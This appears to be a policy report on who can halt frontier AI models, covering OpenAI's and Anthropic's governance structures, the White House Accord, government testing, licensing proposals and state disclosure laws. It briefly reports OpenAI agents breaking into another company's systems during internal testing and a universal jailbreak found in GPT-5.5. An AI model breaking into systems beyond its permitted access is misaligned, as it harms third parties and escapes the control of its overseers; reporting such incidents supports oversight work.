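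It is also unclear how far the committee's power to order a halt extends before a release. The committee oversees both development and deployment, but the memorandum mentions a halt only in connection with releases. In the summer of 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during internal testing, when there was no release to halt.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before a final review. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, calls this encouraging but notes that outsiders don't know which models were involved or why. Because management accepted the two requested delays, they are good evidence that the committee can slow a release, but much weaker evidence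 that it could do so over management's objections.

The Foundation's independence is harder to establish. In September 2026 Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Later that month, about a month before the deadline, the Foundation appointed a second separate director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. The others still sit on both boards, so if the Foundation had to remove the company's directors, most of those voting would be deciding on their own seats. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than the earlier proposals but says of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

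Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The Foundation also has a stake in the company, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and its ability to make grants depends largely on the company's value.

The committee's members work part time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". His description is hard to reconcile with the conditions, which make overruling the company on safety the Foundation's most important job.

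The public could not sue under the memorandum if OpenAI broke the conditions, but California's attorney general could take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major changes. But the 21 days' notice only gives the attorney general warning of a change. To block it, the attorney general would have to use the state's general powers over charities and be willing to face one of the state's most valuable companies in court.

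OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought *Musk v. Altman*, the best-known lawsuit over the company's turn away from nonprofit control. The case went to trial, but as of November 2026 it had not undone the restructuring, and the Foundation still controlled the company. Directors testified under oath in the case, and outsiders would not otherwise have Kolter's account of the delays or Taylor's view of the Foundation.

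### Counting the votes at Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. Anthropic says the trustees hold no shares in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the company's seven co-founders jointly own a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. All the ordinary Class A shares together carry the remaining 49.9%, so their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

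The founders' economic stake is much smaller. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and that a charitable fund's 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. These figures imply that the seven founders own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter, but their shares carry no general vote.

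A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. While the group has exactly three, two of them could control 50.1% of the vote.

The table gives the smallest group that can carry each decision. The rows on board votes and amendments assume Delaware's ordinary rules, and the charter adds requirements for some changes.

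| Decision | Smallest group | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a release, with all seven board seats filled | 4 directors | If the three directors from the general vote object, all four of the trust's directors must agree |
| Halt a release, with one trust seat empty | 4 of 6 directors | Before the listing, the chief executive could break a 3–3 tie |
| Elect the three other directors | 4 of 7 founders | No other shareholder can outvote them |
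| Appoint a trustee | 3 trustees | Three is a majority of either four or five |
| Make an ordinary change to the charter | 4 directors and 4 founders, or 6 people if two are both | At least one of the trust's directors must agree |

If one of the trust's four directors sides with management, a motion to halt a release fails by four votes to three. According to Zinner, filling one of the four seats also requires additional approval, so the trust may be able to fill only three entirely on its own.

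The trust's directors lose their majority on the board if one of their seats is empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found that one of the trust's directors had resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. The remaining trust directors could at best tie a vote against the other three, and the charter then let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, therefore, they could not have stopped a release without winning over Amodei or one of the two other directors, although the trust could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

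The trust can also remove directors it has elected, including one who refuses to act. But finding a replacement takes time, and a model may go on sale before the new director arrives. The trust has no faster way to intervene. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

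It is less clear who decides on a release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's equivalent committee has a written power to halt a release. An assessor should ask Anthropic whether its committee has the same power, and whether any release has changed because a director objected.

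Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, or before a majority of its shares changed hands. But the trustees depend on their directors and on management to learn of an ordinary release in advance.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, which insulates them from shareholders, but management is still somewhat close to the process. The founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee of new appointments. Because Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, that committee does not have to be independent. Its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister.

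In November 2026 the four serving trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers them a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That distinction matters more if the trustees have to judge for themselves whether directors are right about a technical risk than if they mainly pick capable directors.

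Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and vote only on certain limited matters. Earlier versions of the structure gave a similar role to investors. The trust's designers wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders would act as a safeguard, and that its required size would grow as the technology became more powerful. They called the trust a "modest experiment", and it is reasonable to have a way to end a failed experiment. But the same clause lets the people the trust is supposed to restrain remove it if enough of them agree. Judging the trust therefore requires knowing the exact threshold and how many founders and employees it takes to reach it.

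Once the founders' share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up each year. This makes it harder for a hostile buyer to take over the board and abandon the mission, but it also makes it harder for shareholders to remove directors who they think have neglected the mission.

### Companies with a controlling founder or parent

Several of Anthropic's and OpenAI's main rivals have no separate body to protect a mission. Mark Zuckerberg, the chairman and chief executive of Meta, held about 61% of its votes in 2025, through shares that carry ten votes each. He can elect or remove every director, so the board could halt a model against his wishes only until he replaced the directors.

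Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so its leaders answer to a parent company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of its votes in 2025. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. xAI is part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive and controls most of the votes. xAI started as a Nevada benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status in 2024.

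Concentrated control has the advantage of speed. Zuckerberg or Musk could stop a model in an afternoon without persuading four directors. But nobody inside their companies can stop them, so an assessor should look mainly at regulators, courts and large customers.

Anthropic's founders have nearly as much power over general votes as these men, but the trust's four seats keep them from choosing most of the board. Arrangements that favour founders are common among new companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance scholar Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those returns give investors a reason to tolerate founder control, but they don't show whether founders expose the public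 to fewer risks.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the standards of the table above, few boards have had clearer formal power. At the time, the nonprofit board controlled the whole enterprise, no investor could outvote it, and four of its six directors were enough to remove the chief executive.

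Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman and could have hired much of the staff. The crisis also threatened a planned share sale from which many employees stood to make money. If the employees had carried out their threat, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

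A later independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about AI safety, so the episode is not an example of a board trying and failing to halt a dangerous model. It does show that a board with the legal power to dismiss an executive can still fail to make the dismissal last if the staff follow the executive and a rival is ready to hire them.

The directors also weakened their position by giving the public and their own employees a vague reason for their decision and by having no successor whom the staff would accept. A board that had published its evidence and chosen a credible interim leader might have held out longer, though it still could not have countered Microsoft's offer to hire the staff. A contract could bar a major investor from hiring the company's staff during a dispute, but the board would have to negotiate it before taking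 the investor's money.

Delaying a release is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive. Employees lose less from a month's delay, and some may have asked for it. This may be why OpenAI's committee has obtained its delays without a revolt. It suggests that boards should have limited powers they can use often, as well as a drastic one they may never dare to use. Employees and investors would lose far more from a long halt to an important model, which could bring back the pressures of 2023.

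### Whether unusual structures survive commercial pressure

McDonnell and Rozenshtein make a cautious case for structures like these. Regulators may lack the expertise to control AI, and an ordinary company has strong reasons to favour profit over safety, so it makes sense to give control to people who don't depend on shareholders. Some evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations often own large businesses. Studies generally find that these companies perform about as well financially as comparable ones, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. The evidence on their benefits to society is thinner but mostly favourable. However, few of these businesses have had to raise money as quickly as a frontier developer does.

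When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general could negotiate over the safety committee, the directors' duties and the Foundation's powers because OpenAI was a charity. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". If OpenAI had been an ordinary company from the start, no state official would have had that opportunity. Anthropic was never a charity, so no one has comparable authority to enforce its public purpose.

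The same history also supports the opposite view. OpenAI started as a pure nonprofit, added a commercial arm with a cap on investors' returns because donations were not enough, and then removed the cap. At each stage it needed more capital, and investors wanted better terms. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the final deal a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. A planned stock market listing could start the same process again. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that if the structure lowers OpenAI's valuation, the company may ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

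Anthropic's trust, by contrast, has gained a majority of the board, and the listing left that majority in place while protecting the founders from outside shareholders. Spending commitments and supplier contracts can still put financial pressure on the company. Zinner reports commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Several suppliers also own non-voting shares, and their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner points out that having these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. But any director who votes to delay a major model, including one appointed by the trust, has to consider whether the company can still pay its bills.

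Competition affects even a board that faces no such pressure. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down on its own. The company's structure gives its directors the power to slow it down, but the filing suggests they are unlikely to use it unless other developers slow down too.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein fear most that an impressive governance structure will falsely reassure regulators, who will then oversee the company too little. They suggest that regulators could appoint one or a few directors or observers, but not a majority of the board. An observer would give the government early information and would not depend on management for the seat. But the arrangement would also put the government in the boardroom of a company it regulates, and a government that wanted the technology for itself could misuse that position.

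## Dividing oversight between companies and the state

A government can leave developers to police themselves, test models with the developers' consent, authorise private bodies to oversee developers, supervise them through an agency, or forbid them to build frontier models without a licence. Under each arrangement, somebody has to set a safety standard, check whether developers meet it, and stop those that don't.

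| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-policing | The company, alone or with its rivals | Its own staff and an auditor it hires | Management or the board |
| Voluntary government testing | The government designs the test, but the company decides what result is acceptable | Government agencies, if the company agrees | Management or the board |
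| Licensed private overseers | A private body that the government has authorised | The same body, or auditors | Management or the board, though the overseer can withdraw its approval |
| Supervision by an agency | The agency, under a statute | The agency or inspectors it appoints | The agency as well as the company |
| Licensing of development | The agency, under a statute | The agency, before the work begins | The agency, by refusing or withdrawing a licence |

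Under licensing, a model waits until an agency approves it. Under the other arrangements, it goes ahead unless somebody intervenes.

### Self-policing under the White House Accord

The US federal government has mostly chosen to let AI companies police themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of under 400 words. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea at a state dinner the week before and circulated the draft. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

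Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's wording, which describes four layers of control. First, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the company has to ensure that its models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an external auditor or evaluator separately assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

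The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. The table combines the four layers with the dates from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | Who does the work | Who receives the findings | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Staff who train and run the models | The board committee | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
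| Internal checking team | Other staff | The board committee | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | A firm the company hires | The board committee | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
| Independent board committee | Directors | Nobody outside the company | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The board committee is the final recipient of every report. The accord does not require anyone to send the auditor's findings to a regulator, Congress or the public, or to tell an outsider if the committee ignores them. The companies agreed to announce a roadmap for their controls, and the task force can ask about progress when it meets them. But a roadmap describes plans, so outsiders could learn that a company has hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

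The committee is also only as independent as the board. Zuckerberg controls Meta's board, so the people in the final layer of oversight there keep their seats with his consent.

Supporters of the accord emphasise that rivals agreed quickly. Zuckerberg called it "a start" that the whole industry could accept. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it "in many ways a positive step", and an essay in City Journal argues that self-regulation is the approach most likely to produce sensible measures. Company procedures have sometimes stopped a product. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, reports that Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once blocked real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He also argues that the European Union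 largely copied its AI rules from structures companies had already built.

The most detailed criticism comes from Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the US committee that reviews foreign investment, where he negotiated binding agreements with companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. He applies the same standard to the accord in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, a statement nobody can prove false. They use the word "will" only when promising to hold regular meetings.

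Martin slightly understates the commitment, because the closing lines also describe the companies as "committed to doing this". The December dates are even firmer, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. The board review remains vague, because the companies "will aim" to hold it, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

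Enforcement is a more serious weakness. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) who would punish a company that broke it. Barbry added that companies cannot simply ignore such codes. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, so a company that announced an audit would take some legal risk by skipping it, but much less by commissioning a superficial one.

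The accord makes superficial audits easy. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could comply by paying for a thorough investigation, or by hiring a firm that had helped design its controls and limiting the audit to the areas where those controls work best. A second auditor warns in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careless auditors will undercut careful ones. Both writers work for firms that would gain business from stricter rules, but Enron's collapse supports their point about auditors who depend on the company they audit.

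Self-policing gives the people in charge good information and time to act. It does little to make oversight independent, and it lets the company decide the consequences. Martin's main objection is that it doesn't change the company's incentives, because the company still earns more from an extra dollar spent on capability than from one spent on safety.

### Voluntary testing before release

Government testing adds a checker that the company neither chooses nor pays. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer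 of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).

The order gives the government no power to act on a bad result. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licences or permits. If the agencies found on day 29 that a model could disable a power grid, the developer could still legally release it on day 31.

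Industry pressure also shortened the testers' window. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the change from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 in the final order. Trump had delayed signing the earlier draft after objections from investors and others, including his former AI adviser David Sacks.

Officials and the largest companies met in August to settle how voluntary testing would work, but the government kept the resulting framework private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers objected. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since they could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. That reason does not apply to the rules on which models qualify, how long a test takes and what happens afterwards. Small developers need those rules to plan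 releases, and the public needs them to judge whether the government applies them evenly.

Voluntary testing can still have more influence than its legal basis suggests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but containing "significant institutional architecture". Gadinis reports that Anthropic restricted its most capable model to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April 2026, and widened access in July only after the federal government approved. A company that depends on officials' goodwill may treat their advice as an instruction. That can prevent a dangerous release, but it leaves the company without a published standard to follow or a court to appeal to.

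The order covers only hacking and only the weeks before a release, so it leaves out other dangers and earlier stages of development. That period would have started too late to prevent the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which happened during internal testing.

### Private overseers with public authority

Some proposals aim to combine private expertise with legal backing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm caused by carelessness) over what their customers did with their models. For example, a bank that lost money to a criminal using a certified developer's model could sue the criminal but not the developer. The protection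 would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law.

Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competition would show which methods of oversight work. He would have the private bodies oversee companies rather than individual models, because developers adjust their models almost every week. Approving each version separately could require about fifty decisions a year for a single model. Oversight of the company also covers its internal models and research practices.

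The main objection is that the overseers may compete to be lenient. A developer receives the same legal protection from any authorised body, so it has a reason to choose the least demanding one. Suppose the protection is worth $500 million to a developer, a strict overseer's requirements cost it $200 million, and a lax overseer's cost $50 million. The developer gains $300 million under the strict overseer and $450 million under the lax one. If the government sometimes withdraws a lax overseer's authority, and the developer then loses its protection, the sum changes:

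value of the lax overseer = (1 − p) × $500 million − $50 million

Here p is the chance that the developer loses its protection. The lax overseer stops being the better choice once p passes 30%. The figures are invented, but they show how much the scheme would depend on a government willing to act against overseers. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they would have to work in a market with only a handful of clients, where losing one developer might cost an overseer a quarter of its income.

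The scheme also shifts some costs to victims, who lose a possible claim against the company with the most money. And it attracts only developers that fear lawsuits, so if courts rarely held developers liable, the protection would be worth little and a careless company could stay out.

Gadinis prefers a single independent board that writes one standard, with auditors who verify that each developer meets it. His model is international accounting. In 1973 the accountancy profession set up its own committee to write standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee became more independent. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. The board's full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has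 been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

A single standard prevents auditors from competing over what the rules require, but they can still compete over how strictly they apply the rules. An independent board already set American accounting standards when Enron's auditor approved accounts that violated them. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a body under the SEC to inspect auditors.

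The state also played a larger role in the accounting history than Gadinis's argument implies. The profession's committee reformed because a federal agency withheld something the committee wanted. An AI standards board would need similar pressure, such as a rule that government departments may buy models only from developers that pass the audit.

### Supervision and licensing

An agency with statutory powers can force an unwilling developer to cooperate. It can supervise developers, inspecting them while they work and ordering changes when it finds a problem, or it can license them, deciding in advance who may build or release a frontier model. With too few staff, a supervisor misses dangerous models, while a licensing agency delays safe ones or approves applications without reading them properly.

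Leaders of the largest companies have supported versions of both. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence, as Wheeler (2023) recounts in *The three challenges of AI regulation*. But in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week he met congressional leaders, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

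Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most specific recent proposal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal is closer to supervision than licensing, because training could proceed unless the government objected.

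Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has looked further beyond national governments. In 2025 he favoured an international research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, along with a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor unsafe projects. He and Altman both supported Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown.

Critics say such plans would entrench the companies that propose them. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In *Licensing AI is not the answer*, Wheeler (2024) considers licensing impractical and anti-competitive, although he wants a dedicated regulator to enforce standards. Compliance costs do burden small companies more. A programme costing $46 million would have taken 1% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which Martin puts at $4.6 billion, but nearly half the revenue of a company earning $100 million.

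The usual reply is to exempt small companies. A fixed threshold can stop exempting them as the cost of reaching a given capability falls, which Ball expects to happen about tenfold in a year. At that rate, within two years a rule written for models that cost $100 million to build would cover models that cost $1 million. A threshold based on company size would last longer, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

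Amodei's proposed delay would apply mainly to the companies with the strongest models. They would lose time while their rivals caught up, so the delay seems poorly suited to protecting their lead. Self-policing can also favour incumbents. Under the accord, six large companies meet regularly to write safety standards, and smaller developers are not included. Martin notes that Amodei also asked the government to waive competition law so that leading developers could cooperate on safety. Such a waiver deserves at least as much suspicion as a licence, because it would let rivals make agreements with one another. A public regulator could attend their meetings and publish what they decide.

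Gadinis's stronger objection to an agency is that a president could use it to punish a critic or protect a friend. He writes that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. That would include the office Senator John Thune wants, which could block a release, and the new cabinet department Senator Bernie Sanders wants in place before development resumes.

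This is a good reason to limit an agency's discretion, but a private board cannot replace the agency. A board's standard binds a developer only if a government, a court or a large customer attaches consequences to it. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) look for a path between industry self-regulation and strict approval before release, with civil society represented in the process. Civil society groups could object when an agency favoured a company or a president, much as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

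### How the EU, the UK and China divide the work

| Jurisdiction | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Companies, with a classified government test for hacking | Companies, their auditors and, by agreement, government agencies | Companies |
| European Union | Legislators set duties, and a code of practice adds detail | Companies first, then the European Commission | The Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the EU market |
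| United Kingdom | Companies | Companies and, by agreement, the AI Security Institute | Companies |
| China | The state | Companies test, then officials review | The state can refuse registration or suspend a public service |

The European Union comes closest to supervision. Under its AI Act, developers assess the risks of their most capable models themselves, while the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers in August 2026. But the act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear whether the Commission could halt a training run.

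The UK relies on the expertise of its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with developers' consent. Gadinis reports that the institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way to bypass the model's safeguards for many kinds of request) and published the result. Publishing its findings gives the institute some influence, but it cannot stop a developer from releasing a model.

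China's system resembles licensing for services offered to the public. Under rules in force since 2023, companies that offer generative AI able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of the assessment concerns political and social content. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so the state has more formal control over release than over internal development, though it also has many informal ways to influence companies.

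None of these arrangements reaches far beyond its own borders. New Vision reports that on 21 September 2026 more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, but the United States, the UK and China did not join them. In November, governments agreed in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone.

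### Who should set thresholds, run tests and order a halt

A country does not have to choose one arrangement for everything, because different tasks need different strengths.

**Setting a risk threshold.** The public should decide how much risk is acceptable, because the developer would bear only part of the harm. For example, a release might earn a developer $2 billion, while an attack using the model would cost the world $100 billion, of which the developer would have to pay $5 billion. The developer would expect to profit as long as the chance of an attack was below 40% (2 ÷ 5). If the $2 billion were the whole benefit to society, the release would be worthwhile for the public only if that chance was below 2% (2 ÷ 100). Benefits to customers would raise the public's limit, but the total benefit would have to reach $40 billion for that limit to match the developer's.

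A legislature should therefore set the acceptable level of risk in general terms, and an independent board like the one Gadinis describes should turn that level into tests and scores. The board could revise the scores as models change, which a legislature would do too slowly. Developers should advise the board and remain free to set stricter limits. An agency could veto appointments to the board but should not be able to change a score during a dispute over a particular model.

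**Running tests.** Developers should run the first tests, since they can examine a model throughout training and fix problems early. External evaluators should then repeat the most important ones. The standards board should assign each evaluator and pay it from a levy on all developers, so that no developer can choose a lenient one. Government laboratories should run tests that depend on classified knowledge, as they do under the June order. If the government ran every test, it would need to hire a large share of the few specialists, leaving fewer people outside government who could check its work.

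More than one body should be able to order a halt, because a mistaken halt usually costs a developer some revenue, whereas nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. The developer's management and board should keep their power to stop work immediately. An evaluator that finds a model over the threshold should have to tell the agency and the company at the same time. It should not order the halt itself, because a private body has no public mandate to close down another company's work.

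The agency should be able to halt a training run, a release or internal use for a short period, perhaps 14 days, if it gives written reasons. It should need a court's approval to extend the halt. A president could still start a halt for political reasons, but would have to persuade a judge to extend it.

The opposite danger is that a president could tell the agency to do nothing. To guard against this, the law could make it illegal to release a model that exceeds the threshold unless the agency publishes its reasons for an exception. People with a stake in the outcome could then ask a court to enforce the law. This would be a narrow form of licensing, and the great majority of models would not have to wait for a permit.

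All of this would need legislation. In the meantime, the accord's signatories could tell their auditors to send a copy of every report to a public agency. The agency could not use a report to stop a model, but it would know about any warning that a board ignored.

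## Writing a disclosure law and giving it consequences

Three American states and the European Union have turned some of the developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. California was the first state to do so, and its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that late amendments brought it closer to California's law but left some marked differences. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

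Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three states coordinated their laws deliberately. Long passages of the laws are nearly identical, which supports this view. Where the laws differ, legislators probably disagreed or changed their minds.

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Most large developers signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show the European Commission that it complies in some other way.

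The table compares the EU's act and code with the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Decision | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Training used more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Presumption of "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations |
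| Which companies have the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Same | Same | Any provider of such a model |
| What to publish | Safety framework, report on each released model | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk (code) |
| What to report privately | Summaries of risks from internal use, incidents | Same, plus a registration statement | Same, plus a registration statement | Full framework and model reports (code), incidents |
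| How fast to report an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (code) |
| What the company may redact | Trade secrets and sensitive security information | Same | Same, but the auditor sees everything | Sensitive material in the public summaries |
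| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office for registration | Attorney general, with the emergency management agency for registration | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
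| When it applies | January 2026 | January 2027 | Framework and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

### Trust but verify

SB 53 follows an approach that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues called "trust but verify" in their report for California's governor. Developers have most of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions, but it requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Government bodies then check their claims.

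*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, examines how to put this into practice. It describes an "evidence dilemma": a government that regulates early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. The study argues that California's first decisions will shape its oversight for years, especially those about which companies to include, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. It also recommends that the state strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

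SB 53 currently relies much more on trust than on verification. A developer has to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but the law sets no minimum, so a developer that used them very little could say so and still comply. Developers write the summaries that the state's Office of Emergency Services receives. The attorney general can sue over a false statement but first has to discover that it is false. Illinois's yearly audit is the clearest attempt to add verification, and a California bill of December 2026 also deals with auditing.

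A shortage of staff is another obstacle. The Office of Emergency Services needs people like the study's dozen writers, but Anthropic can pay them more. One of the writers has since joined the office, and another has joined Anthropic.

### Whom to cover

Under the state laws, a frontier model is one whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to train it to reason, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would bring the model under the law. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

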